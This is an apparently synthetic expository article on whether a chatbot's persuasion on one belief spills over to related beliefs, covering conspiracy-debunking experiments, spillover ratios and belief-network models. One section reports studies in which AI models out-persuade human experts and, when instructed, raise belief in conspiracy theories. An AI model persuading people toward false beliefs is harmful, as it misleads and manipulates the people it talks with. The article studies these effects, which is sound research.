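# When a chatbot changes one belief, do related beliefs change too?

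## What spillover is and how it is measured

In persuasion research, spillover is a change in one belief caused by an argument about a different one. Suppose a woman believes that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. She talks for eight minutes with a chatbot that responds to her reasons with evidence against them, and by the end she is less sure. Before and after the conversation, she also rates the claim that government agencies help distribute illegal drugs to ethnic minorities, which the conversation never mentions. If her belief in that claim also drops because of the conversation, the persuasion has spilled over.

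Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran an experiment of this form with roughly 750 Americans and GPT-4 Turbo. The *focal belief* is the claim that the chatbot argues about. An *untargeted belief* is one that researchers measure before and after the conversation but that the chatbot does not argue about. The *spillover ratio* is the effect on an untargeted belief divided by the effect on the focal belief. A ratio of 0 means that the untargeted belief did not change, and a ratio of 0.25 means that it changed a quarter as much as the focal belief. The size of the ratio for different beliefs is evidence about whether people hold their beliefs separately, as expressions of one general outlook, or as a network of linked beliefs.

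### The standard experiment

In most chatbot experiments on persuasion, participants begin by rating one or more claims from 0 to 100. In the 2024 experiment, 0 meant "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, then described in their own words a theory that they found convincing. The model summarized the description in one sentence, and participants rated that sentence too.

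A computer then assigns each participant at random to one of two conversations. In the persuasive one, the chatbot argues against the focal belief (or for it, in some studies). In the irrelevant one it talks about something else: Costello and colleagues used the American medical system, firefighters, and whether dogs are better than cats. After three rounds of exchange, everyone rates the same claims again. The researchers compare the two groups:

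effect = (average change in the persuaded group) − (average change in the control group)

Researchers estimate the chatbot's effect on the focal belief and on each untargeted belief. The spillover ratio is the effect on an untargeted belief divided by the effect on the focal belief. In practice, many researchers estimate these effects with a regression that predicts the second rating from the first rating and the group, which reduces noise.

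The control group is needed because ratings change even without persuasion. People who rate a theory at 85 have often rated it a little higher than they usually would, so their next rating tends to be lower, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This probably explains why, in the control group of the 2024 experiment, ratings of theories that participants first placed above the midpoint fell by 3.3 points although nobody had argued against them.

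Questionnaires can also change beliefs, and this is the more serious problem for measuring spillover. The political scientist Philip Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist McGuire scattered logically connected statements through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, but a week later the students answered the same questions more consistently. Asking about two related beliefs can make them more consistent, so a study without a control group could mistake the effect of its own questionnaire for spillover. The control group answers the same questions, so subtracting its change in beliefs removes that effect. It also has a conversation with an AI about an irrelevant topic, so that both groups have spent a while talking with an AI.

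The 2024 figures show the arithmetic. Belief in the focal theory fell by 16.8 points more in the persuaded group than in the control group. Average belief in the 15 well-known theories fell by 3.05 points in the persuaded group and rose by 1.64 in the control group, a difference of about 4.7. The spillover ratio is therefore 4.7 divided by 16.8, or 0.28. (Errors in the data and the screening of participants later came to light. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors report that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.)

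Points on a scale are hard to compare across studies because a five-point difference means more when people give similar answers than when their answers vary widely. Researchers therefore often report an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. In the 2024 study, the effect was d = 1.15 on the focal theory and d = 0.21 on the other theories. The ratio between them is 0.18, compared with 0.28 when the same experiment is measured in points. The ratios presumably differ because the study kept only people who rated their focal theory at 50 or more, which narrowed the spread of those ratings and made each point add more to *d*. Both ratios are correct, but a ratio in points from one study is not directly comparable to a ratio in *d* from another.

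Any such ratio also depends on how far beliefs can move. Participants in the 2024 experiment gave the 15 theories an average rating of about 39 at the start, and a theory that someone rates at 5 can fall by only 5 points, however persuasive the conversation. Small effects require large samples, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Detecting an effect of d = 0.21 takes about thirty times as many people as detecting one of d = 1.15 with the same reliability. A study with just enough participants to show that its chatbot persuades people will usually be far too small to detect spillover, so "no significant spillover" from such a study is weak evidence that there was none.

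### Opinions that go together and opinions that move together

Surveys show which opinions tend to occur in the same people, but not whether changing one opinion changes the others. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, distinguished two kinds of constraint between opinions. *Static constraint* is how well one can predict a person's other opinions from one known opinion. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising private industries. *Dynamic constraint* is the probability that a change in one opinion would require, from that person's point of view, some adjustment in others.

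Static constraint can be strong even when there is no dynamic constraint. For example, Americans who are pro-choice on abortion also tend to oppose the death penalty (Grossmann 2022, *How we connect our political beliefs*). In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 50 are pro-choice, and 40 of those oppose the death penalty. The other 50 are against abortion, and 40 of those support the death penalty. Anyone who knows a resident's view on abortion can guess their view on the death penalty correctly 80 times in 100.

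Now a chatbot persuades 20 of the abortion opponents to become pro-choice. Of those 20, 16 support the death penalty and 4 oppose it. If the townspeople took both opinions from their party or church, and never derived one from the other, those 20 have no reason to reconsider the death penalty. The number of residents who support it stays at 50, so the spillover ratio is zero. The static pattern has weakened, though, because the same guess is now right only 68 times in 100.

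Converse thought that many political opinions go together either because something, such as a person's place in society, produces each of them separately, or because a small number of thinkers and politicians assemble a set of positions that followers then learn. In his terms, followers learn *what goes with what* but not necessarily *why*, and only knowing why would give them a reason to revise one belief after giving up another. These sets can combine positions that an outsider wouldn't expect to find together. The Shakers, a religious sect, withdrew from the world, dressed plainly and lived in celibacy, but unlike the Amish they prized technical progress, and they built a prototype of the washing machine.

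Weak static constraint does not rule out dynamic constraint either. Brandt points out in the interview that a survey correlation is one figure for the whole sample, while individuals differ in which opinions they connect and how strongly. If half the people surveyed saw opposition to abortion as a reason to oppose executions, and the other half saw it as a reason to support them, the correlation could be near zero even though everyone would adjust one opinion after changing the other.

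Measuring dynamic constraint therefore means changing one opinion and watching the rest. Before the experiments, a few researchers used large political events, such as the thaw between the United States and the Soviet Union or the attacks of September 11, 2001. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, explain the trouble with this: such events bear on many issues at once, so opinions on several of them may shift independently. Their own scheme has two attitudes, A and B, and a piece of information that bears directly on A but not on B. Researchers give the information to people at random. If only A moves, the two attitudes are not dynamically constrained. If both move, the result is ambiguous, because the information may have reached B by some route of its own. (In their survey experiments, as in the 2,414-person experiment that *Dynamic Constraint and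 Other Beautiful Lies* describes, mostly A moved alone.)

The requirement that the information bear only on A is hard to meet in a chatbot conversation, because a model that answers freely does not stay on one topic as closely as a prepared paragraph does. Costello and colleagues note that their chatbot encouraged critical thinking as well as supplying evidence, and advice to think critically applies to any conspiracy theory. If belief in untargeted theories falls after such a conversation, random assignment shows that the conversation caused the drop, but not that the change in the focal belief did. Participants may have revised their beliefs about the other theories directly, and might have done so even if they still believed the focal one.

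### Parallel claims, dependent attitudes and later events

Researchers have looked for spillover in three rather different places, and each raises its own difficulty of measurement.

A *parallel claim* is related to the focal belief but doesn't logically depend on it. The standard example is the 15 conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiment. Whether fraud decided an election has no logical bearing on whether government agencies distribute drugs, so a person can drop one belief and keep the other without being inconsistent. Something other than logic must therefore explain any spillover between them.

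A *dependent attitude* is a feeling or preference for which the focal belief supplies a reason. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that after a chatbot argued against these theories, favourability toward Jews rose among participants who had begun with an unfavourable view. One would expect spillover to be strongest for dependent attitudes, but the dependence can run the other way. A person may accept a theory about a group because they already dislike the group, and losing the theory then removes a justification but leaves the dislike in place. Finseraas and Kotsadam, in an earlier study reviewed by Coppock and Green, found that exposure to immigrants reduced negative stereotypes about them but did not change policy preferences on immigration. Because belief in a claim and feeling toward a group are measured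 on different scales, a ratio of their changes in points means little, and the standardised effect size d is the better unit.

The remaining case is a *later event*, one that had not happened at the time of the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 US adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. If researchers return to such participants after a new event, they can test whether those who talked with the persuasive chatbot see less conspiracy in it than the other group does. Participants can't rate a theory about an event before it happens, so there is no first rating to compare against. The comparison depends entirely on random assignment and on similar people from both groups returning for the follow-up.

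### Why the question matters now

In text conversations, chatbots have become more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders, using the design set out above. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about a UK policy, and then gave a second rating, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online recruits did, 5.6 further than the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 further than professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. It moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. When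 debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, AI was still 4.1 points ahead. In a final study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7.

AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from volume. It disappeared when the researchers limited AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them. With that many claims in a conversation about one policy, some presumably bear on beliefs that nobody asked about.

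The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, most of them about ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. At a spillover ratio of 0.28, a focal effect of 1.9 points would produce about half a point of spillover, which would be very hard to detect.

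Participants in these attitude studies rated only the policy stance under discussion, so the results do not show whether related beliefs changed too. This is the usual practice. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, observe that most existing studies measure belief in a proposition before and after an intervention. They mainly object that this hides what happens during the conversation, but they add that beliefs are connected. For example, somebody who comes to think that short videos reduce attention span has a new reason to think that social media make people stupid.

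The gap matters more because chatbots can promote false beliefs as well as correct them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. If persuasion spills over when a chatbot debunks a theory, it may also spill over when a chatbot promotes one, and a study that measures belief only in the focal claim would then understate the damage.

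## Three models of how beliefs are connected, and what each predicts

Suppose a chatbot lowers a woman's belief in one claim from 64 to 47 on a 100-point scale. To predict whether and how her other beliefs will change, we need a model of how her beliefs depend on each other.

The *single-number model* describes a person's belief state as one rating of one claim, as most persuasion experiments do in practice. Strictly, it makes no prediction about spillover, because it contains no second belief. But anyone who treats the rating as a complete description of what the person believes should expect every untargeted belief to stay the same, so the natural prediction to attach to the model is a spillover ratio of zero.

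Even a single belief rating may be less stable than it looks. Wyer and Albarracín (2005) explain in *Belief Formation Organization and Change* that some theorists assume people keep their beliefs in memory in a stable, organised form, while others think people work out how certain they are only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. If the second group is right, a conversation could lower a rating just by bringing different facts to mind, and it could also lower the ratings of any other beliefs those facts bear on.

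### One outlook behind many beliefs

In the *general-outlook model*, a single disposition drives many beliefs at once. For conspiracy theories it would be a tendency to see hidden plots behind events. The model has one line for each belief:

belief i = (loading i × outlook) + part specific to i

The loading is a fixed number that measures how strongly the outlook affects that belief. Suppose each unit of outlook adds 20 points to a person's rating of an election-fraud theory and 10 points to her rating of a theory about government drug dealing. If a conversation lowers her outlook by half a unit, the ratings fall by 10 and 5 points, a spillover ratio of 0.5. If the conversation instead lowers only the part of her election-fraud rating that is specific to that theory, by 10 points, her rating of the drug-dealing theory doesn't change.

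Psychologists call such an outlook a *latent variable* because researchers don't measure it directly but infer it from the answers it presumably causes. Causation runs one way, from the outlook to the beliefs. *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) compares the answers to thermometers, which agree because they respond to the same temperature, not because one affects another. To extend the comparison, holding ice against one thermometer lowers its reading and leaves the others alone. In this model, an argument against one conspiracy theory can therefore change belief in others only if it also changes the outlook.

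Dalege and colleagues think this model is wrong for attitudes because it rules out any direct influence between beliefs, while a long line of research suggests that people adjust their beliefs to fit each other. They also argue that if one belief truly changed, the others would have to change by the same amount, because the model treats all remaining variation as random error. But if the specific part can hold real content, such as what somebody has read about ballot counting in Georgia, one belief can change permanently while the outlook stays the same.

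### Change that passes between linked beliefs

A *belief network* is a set of points, one for each belief, with links of differing strength along which change can pass. In persuasion research the idea goes back at least to the psychologist William McGuire, who in 1960 treated two connected beliefs as parts of a syllogism: A is true; if A is true, then B is true; therefore B is true. Anyone who becomes less sure of A should then become less sure of B. Ten years later Robert Wyer and a colleague, Goldberg, pointed out that B might be true for other reasons even if A is false, and wrote:

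P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Here P(A) is how probable a person thinks A is, from 0 to 1, and P(B given A) is how probable she would think B if she were sure of A. According to Wyer and Albarracín, when people rate each of these quantities from 0 to 10, the formula, which has no adjustable numbers, typically predicts their rating of B to within half a point.

Wyer (1970), in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, tested whether the formula also predicts change. He gave 49 undergraduates two-part descriptions of nine hypothetical situations. The first part made an event A seem unlikely, and the second made it seem more likely. After each part, the students estimated the probabilities of A and of a related event B. The formula accurately predicted how much their estimates of B changed, and it did better than McGuire's 1960 version.

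A network model predicts this kind of spillover, but the conditions favoured it. B was an invented event, so the students had no settled opinion about it and nothing else to keep their estimate of it from changing. They also estimated A and B in the same session, which may have produced what McGuire named the *Socratic effect*, the gain in consistency that comes from merely answering related questions.

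In a 1976 experiment that Wyer and Albarracín review, the Socratic effect appeared only among people who had rated the conclusion before the premises. Their beliefs were more consistent in the second session than in the first. People who rated the premises first were already consistent, presumably because they fitted their rating of the conclusion to the premises. A change in belief may therefore spread more easily from premises to a conclusion than from a conclusion to its premises. Another study found the Socratic effect among Western participants but not Asian ones.

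Links between beliefs can also be new. In a 1984 experiment from the same review, Wyer and Hartwick had people read a list of statements that included a cause (heavy trucks destroy highway paving) and a possible consequence (a lower weight limit for trucks). Several days later, remembering one statement helped people remember the other, but only if they had earlier judged how likely the consequence was or how desirable the cause was. Judging the consequence's desirability or the cause's likelihood had no such effect. The link seems to have formed when people used one statement to judge the other. A chatbot that brings up one claim as a reason to doubt another might create a link in the same way. If so, the conversation would partly create the network of beliefs that a researcher hoped to observe.

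### Three arguments with the same effect on the focal belief

A *Bayesian network* extends Wyer's formula to any number of beliefs. Arrows run from some beliefs to others, and each belief has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the beliefs that point to it. The rules of probability then determine how a change in one place affects the rest. (Researchers have since fitted such a network to people's conversations with chatbots.)

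A small example with invented numbers shows why the focal rating alone reveals so little. A woman has the following beliefs:

- T: officials routinely cover things up. P(T) = 0.60.
- A, the focal claim: fraud decided the 2020 election. P(A given T) = 0.8 and P(A given not T) = 0.4.
- B, an untargeted claim: government agencies help distribute drugs. P(B given T) = 0.7 and P(B given not T) = 0.2.

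From these numbers, P(A) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and P(B) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

She has also seen a video that appears to show workers slipping extra ballots into the count. S is the belief that the video is genuine. P(S) is 0.5, and S is independent of T. She gives A a probability of 0.95 if T and S are both true, 0.65 if only T is true, 0.6 if only S is true, and 0.2 if neither is. Averaging over S gives the same 0.8 and 0.4 as above.

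Suppose first that the chatbot proves that the video is fake. S drops to zero, and P(A) becomes 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.47. The video was not evidence about whether officials cover things up in general, so T stays at 0.60 and B at 0.50.

Now suppose that the chatbot does not address the video and instead presents evidence against the fraud itself, such as a recount, just strong enough to lower A to 0.47. This also makes T less plausible, because election fraud would have been an instance of it. She would give T a probability of 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75 if she were sure that A was true, and 0.12 / 0.36 = 0.33 if she were sure that A was false. T therefore falls to 0.47 × 0.75 + 0.53 × 0.33, or about 0.53, which lowers B to about 0.465.

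Or the chatbot might say little about the election and instead argue that officials rarely manage to keep anything secret. If T falls to 0.175, then P(A) is again 0.175 × 0.8 + 0.825 × 0.4 = 0.47. But P(B) = 0.175 × 0.7 + 0.825 × 0.2 ≈ 0.29.

| What the chatbot argues | T | A | B | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the conversation) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 | |
| The video is fake | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0 |
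| A recount found no fraud | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.465 | 0.21 |
| Officials rarely manage a cover-up | 0.175 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.25 |

A researcher who measured only the focal belief would record the same 17-point drop each time. The ratio can exceed 1 because, in this example, B depends more on T (a difference of 0.5) than A does (a difference of 0.4).

A measured ratio doesn't show which argument changed the beliefs, either. Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiment found a ratio of 0.28. In the example, a chatbot would produce that ratio if it lowered S to 0.12 and T to about 0.50. Evidence like the recount would also produce it if the connection between A and B were slightly stronger.

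The recount's ratio of 0.21 follows from Wyer's formula. Write the formula once with the old P(A) and once with the new one, keep P(B given A) and P(B given not A) the same, and subtract:

change in B = [P(B given A) − P(B given not A)] × change in A

In the example, P(B given A) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.575. P(B given not A) is 0.367 by the same method. The difference is 0.208, and multiplying it by −0.17 gives a change in B of −0.035.

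Revising P(A) while holding those two conditional probabilities fixed is called *Jeffrey's rule*, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It covers evidence that makes a claim more or less likely without settling it. The rule is right only when the new information bears on B solely through A.

Exposing the video breaks this condition. If she still believes in the fraud without the video, she must be relying more on T, so P(B given A) rises from 0.575 to 0.615 and P(B given not A) from 0.367 to 0.398. These increases exactly offset the lower P(A), so P(B) stays at 0.50. The argument about cover-ups breaks the condition in the opposite direction, by lowering the two conditional probabilities to 0.35 and 0.23.

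A real recount may not satisfy the condition either. Officials carry out recounts, so someone who thinks officials cover things up has reason to discount the result. The strength of the evidence then depends on T as well as A, so the simple rule no longer gives the right answer.

### Attitudes that pull each other into line

The Causal Attitude Network, which Dalege and colleagues proposed in 2016, describes how people's reactions tend to settle, logically or not, whereas a Bayesian network describes what a consistent reasoner would believe. Its points are reactions to one object, such as a presidential candidate, including feelings and actions as well as beliefs. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) notes that the model resembles McGuire's later work on "thought systems". *Theoretical Note* (2025) places it in a broader family of constraint-satisfaction models, in which each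 link is a constraint and the beliefs settle into an arrangement that satisfies the constraints as far as possible.

The mathematics comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Each reaction xᵢ is +1 if the person endorses it and −1 if not. Every pattern of reactions has an energy:

H(x) = −Σ τᵢxᵢ − Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The threshold τᵢ is the person's disposition to endorse reaction i regardless of the others. The weight ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j, and the second sum runs over all linked pairs. A positive weight favours agreement between the two. One would expect it, for example, between thinking nuclear power safe and thinking it a good investment, two of the beliefs in *Nuclear Energy Acceptance in Poland* (2023), a survey study that used the same model. A negative weight favours one without the other. Inconsistent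 patterns have high energy, and high energy makes a pattern improbable:

P(x) = exp(−βH(x)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions*, interpret β as the pressure towards consistency. The 2016 version in effect sets β to 1. If two beliefs have thresholds of zero and a weight of 0.5 between them, they agree half the time at β = 0, as they would by chance, 73% of the time at β = 1, and 98% of the time at β = 4.

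The 2016 paper's running example is Bob, who in 2008 thinks that Barack Obama is competent, intelligent and a good leader. Each judgment has a threshold of 0.3, and each pair of judgments is connected by a weight of 0.5. Somebody then makes a strong case against Obama's competence, which lowers the threshold for that judgment to −0.3. The formula gives a 44% chance that Bob now holds all three judgments, a 24% chance that he holds none of them, and an 11% chance that he gives up competence alone. If he changes his mind about competence, he will probably give up at least one of the other judgments too.

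One can calculate a spillover ratio from the same numbers by dividing the fall in the related belief by the fall in the focal belief. The probability that Bob thinks Obama competent falls from 0.79 to 0.53, and the probability that he thinks him intelligent falls from 0.79 to 0.65, a ratio of about 0.5. With weights of 0.1, competence falls from 0.67 to 0.38 and intelligence from 0.67 to 0.65, a ratio of 0.1. With weights of 1, competence falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and intelligence from 0.85 to 0.65, a ratio of 0.9. When the links are stronger, the focal belief changes somewhat less, but a larger share of its change carries over to the related belief.

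Real links between beliefs differ in strength, so the model also predicts which beliefs a change will affect most. Dalege and colleagues estimated networks from a 1984 survey of 2,257 Americans. In the network for Ronald Reagan, negative feelings formed a separate cluster, so a change in one should mostly affect the others. The judgment with the strongest connections overall was whether Reagan cared about people like oneself. A belief this central should be hard to change, but if it does change, many others should change too.

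The evidence on central beliefs is mixed. In *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, Cassario and Brandt (2024) had participants rate how much pairs of political attitudes and identities go together, producing a separate network for each person. The more central attitudes were more stable over time. But Cassario and Brandt also cite an experiment by Brandt and Vallabha in which central attitudes were no harder to change by persuasion than peripheral ones. That experiment covered policy issues and left out party identity, which may be the most central element for many people.

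### Attention and other people

*Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) adds a person's beliefs about what other people think. A man who thinks vaccines are both effective and dangerous has an inconsistency among his own beliefs. If he also thinks his friends reject vaccines, his belief that vaccines are effective conflicts with what he thinks his friends believe, and he may be wrong about them.

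Each kind of inconsistency has an energy much like the one above, except that a belief can now take any value between −1 and 1. What the person feels also depends on attention:

felt dissonance = (attention to own beliefs × personal energy) + (attention to others' views × social energy)

People tend to move towards beliefs that lower this total, but with little attention they change their beliefs more or less at random with respect to consistency. In this theory, spillover therefore depends partly on what a person is attending to. The same woman might revise a related belief only when a conversation makes her dwell on the connection. She might also give up the focal belief but keep a related one because she thinks her friends hold it.

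Two surveys, of 973 and 669 Americans, support parts of the theory. Inconsistency among people's own beliefs best predicted their reported discomfort about those beliefs, and inconsistency with what they thought their friends believed best predicted their discomfort about differing from friends. The corresponding result for mistaken ideas of friends' views was unreliable. *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (2021), which tested an earlier model of the same type, found only partial support for the expected relation between a person's energy and feelings of dissonance. These results are about how inconsistency feels, and do not show how much changing one belief changes others.

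### Belief offloading: a proposal about cascades

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) also draws on network ideas to propose what relying on chatbots might do to people's beliefs. It defines *belief offloading* as using an outside resource, such as a chatbot, to form, maintain or revise a belief. To meet the paper's conditions, a person must adopt the belief because of what the chatbot produced, then reason or act on it, and the belief must continue to guide them later and in other settings. The paper suggests that a cascade may then follow, in which the belief leads to related beliefs and changes the links between existing ones.

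In one of their examples, a user wants help wording a complaint to a romantic partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user concludes that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument because of this, and eventually forms further negative beliefs about the partner.

Guingrich and colleagues take their network from the BENDING model of Vlasceanu and colleagues, which links beliefs to evidence and to perceived social norms. In their proposal, change spreads in proportion to the strength of each link, and a change in a central belief affects more of the other beliefs. They offer this as a conceptual account, without data or a formula for calculating a spillover ratio, and describe the size and direction of the effects as empirical questions.

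Their most plausible route to a cascade begins when a person lets a chatbot decide which news sources are reliable and then believes what those sources report. The belief about which sources are reliable plays the same part as T in the worked example, where a change in T moved B further than it moved A. But in the Causal Attitude Network, the links that would spread a change from a central belief to other beliefs also make the central belief harder to change. Ratings taken minutes after one conversation can't settle whether such a cascade happens, because offloading requires the person to keep the belief and act on it.

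### Why one survey can fit both an outlook and a network

Researchers often estimate belief networks from a survey that many people answer once. A common choice for the link between two beliefs is the *partial correlation*, which is how far two answers still go together after one adjusts for the answers to all the other questions. With three beliefs and ordinary correlations r, it is:

partial correlation of A and B = (r_AB − r_AT × r_BT) / √[(1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_BT²)]

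In a population where T, A and B have the probabilities from the worked example, the correlation is 0.20 between A and B, 0.41 between A and T, and 0.49 between B and T. Since 0.41 × 0.49 is also 0.20, the partial correlation between A and B, controlling for T, is zero, and the network correctly shows no direct link between election fraud and drug dealing. But if the questionnaire omits T, the network shows a link of 0.20 between A and B, even though neither influences the other.

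Even if a survey includes the right questions, partial correlations from that single survey still describe differences between people, as Cassario and Brandt object. In his interview with Grossmann, Brandt adds that correlations from one survey closely resemble correlations between people's average answers over ten years. The single-survey correlations mostly reflect which camp people have long belonged to.

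There is also a mathematical obstacle. Take an Ising network in which the weight between any two beliefs is the product of two numbers, one for each belief: ωᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. Because each xᵢ is +1 or −1, its square is always 1, and the sum over pairs becomes:

Σ λᵢλⱼxᵢxⱼ = ½(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … )² − a constant

For any number s, exp(½s²) equals the average of exp(Gs) when G follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Putting the bracketed sum in place of s, with β = 1, gives:

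P(x) is proportional to the average, over G, of exp[(τ₁ + λ₁G)x₁] × exp[(τ₂ + λ₂G)x₂] × …

When G is fixed, this expression is a product of separate factors, one for each belief, so the beliefs are independent of each other. G therefore behaves like a general outlook with loadings λ, although its distribution across people need not be a bell curve. The network and the outlook model give every set of answers the same probability, so no sample of one-time answers, however large, could distinguish them.

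The two models still make different predictions about persuasion. Forcing one belief to −1 makes the beliefs with positive links to it less likely in the network model, but changes no other beliefs in the outlook model.

A network with other weights may not match a single outlook. Clusters such as negative feelings about Reagan would be hard for one outlook to explain, but adding a second or third can often restore the fit. Dalege and colleagues consider the two approaches equally able to explain correlations, and they argue for networks on the basis of psychological plausibility. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) also notes that network methods can find meaningful structure in data that a common cause produced.

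Dalege and colleagues (2017) analysed 20 networks of reactions to US presidential candidates between 1980 and 2012, with 16,988 respondents. The shorter the average distance between reactions in a network, meaning the higher their correlations, the better those reactions predicted the vote (r = −0.95 between distance and predictive accuracy). The Causal Attitude Network predicts this pattern, but a general outlook on each candidate would also produce it, because larger loadings on that outlook would raise both the correlations among the reactions and their correlations with the vote.

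### Where the predictions differ

The models can make different predictions about an experiment that changes one belief. For the general-outlook model, the table assumes that the chatbot changes only the outlook. For the network model, it assumes that the chatbot changes the focal belief and that any further change spreads from there along the links.

| | Single number | General outlook | Belief network |
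|---|---|---|---|
| Which untargeted beliefs change | None | All beliefs with a loading, in proportion to it | Mainly close neighbours of the focal belief |
| Ratio from A to B, and from B to A | 0 and 0 | Reciprocals, such as 0.5 and 2 | Depends on the link; 0.21 and 0.19 in the worked example |
| Direction of change | None | Fixed by the signs of the loadings | Fixed by the links, so some beliefs can rise as others fall |

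Spillover from a general outlook is uniform only if all the loadings are equal. The outlook model more firmly predicts that the untargeted beliefs will keep the same ranking, by how far they move, whichever claim is debated. Suppose a theory about vaccines has a loading of 30 and a theory about drug dealing has a loading of 10. A change in outlook should then move the vaccine theory three times as far as the drug dealing theory, whether the change began with a debate about the Moon landings or one about election fraud. In a network, the ranking depends on which claim is debated. Doubts about the Moon landing theory, for example, should mostly affect other beliefs about NASA.

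This test can fail to distinguish a network from a general outlook if the network has a hub, a belief that many others depend on. If T is the hub and a chatbot persuades someone that officials rarely manage cover-ups, other beliefs change in proportion to how much they depend on T, as they would under a general outlook. The two models predict different results when the chatbot argues only about the election. In a network, evidence against the fraud can weaken T and, through T, the drugs theory. A general outlook does not respond to a change in one of its effects, so the drugs theory would stay the same.

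Symmetry is harder to use to tell the models apart, because the ratios 0.5 and 2 apply only when the whole change runs through the outlook. If most of the change is specific to the focal belief, both ratios shrink, and the outlook model can produce small spillovers in both directions, as a network does. Spillovers in a network aren't always symmetric either. Under Jeffrey's rule, the ratios from A to B and from B to A differ whenever the person is more certain about one claim than the other, and experiments on the Socratic effect suggest that people revise conclusions more readily than premises.

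Correlations with opposite signs distinguish a single outlook from a network more clearly. If one outlook underlies all the beliefs, the sign of the correlation between any two is the product of the signs of their loadings. So if A correlates positively with B, and B with C, then A and C can't correlate negatively. A network allows that pattern, which *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) describes as an unbalanced triad and treats as a way to represent dissonance.

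Rival conspiracy theories about one event are a simple case. Suppose somebody thinks that a politician's death was a government killing with probability 0.5, a killing by a foreign power with probability 0.3, and an accident with probability 0.2. Only one of these can be true, so P(foreign given government) = 0 and P(foreign given not government) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A chatbot then presents evidence that the government was not involved, and the first probability falls to 0.3. By Jeffrey's rule, belief in the foreign plot changes by (0 − 0.6) × (−0.2) = 0.12, rising from 0.30 to 0.42. If the chatbot had instead weakened the person's general tendency to see plots, belief in both conspiracy theories would have fallen.

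## Experiments that debunk one conspiracy theory and measure belief in others

Most of the evidence on spillover between conspiracy theories comes from the first of the two studies Costello and colleagues published in 2024. It had 774 participants, six in ten of whom had the persuasive conversation. The focal theories were most often about aliens (14%), the assassination of John F. Kennedy (12%) and COVID-19 (12%). The table shows how much belief changed in the focal theory and in 15 well-known theories.

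| Change in belief, in points | Persuaded group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal theory | about −18 | about −1 | −16.8 |
| Other theories | −3.05 | +1.64 | −4.7 |
| Other theories that the person already believed | −9.39 | −3.32 | −6.1 |

The 4.7-point difference gives the spillover ratio of 0.28. About a third of that difference comes from a rise in the control group, which has no obvious cause. Between the two ratings, people in both groups wrote about a theory they found convincing and the evidence for it, which may have made other theories seem a little more plausible. If so, the persuasive conversation also had to offset that rise, and the full 4.7 points is the right measure. Without a control group, the researchers would have divided 3.05 by about 18 and found a ratio of only 0.17.

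Among theories that a participant had rated above 50 at the start, the difference between the groups was larger, at 6.1 points (d = 0.53, against 0.21 for all the other theories). That is a ratio of 0.36. But these theories also started higher, and in proportion to their starting point they did not move more than the rest. Their average starting point was about 78, so 6.1 points is roughly 8% of it, whereas 4.7 points is 12% of the starting average of 39 for the whole list.

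The theories that people doubted must therefore account for a good part of the spillover. The control group's average rating rose even though its ratings of believed theories fell, so its ratings of doubted theories must have risen, which is regression to the mean again, but upwards. If we assume that participants believed about a third of the theories on the list, ratings of the doubted ones rose by about 4 points in the control group and stayed level in the persuaded group. This difference would account for roughly half of the measured spillover.

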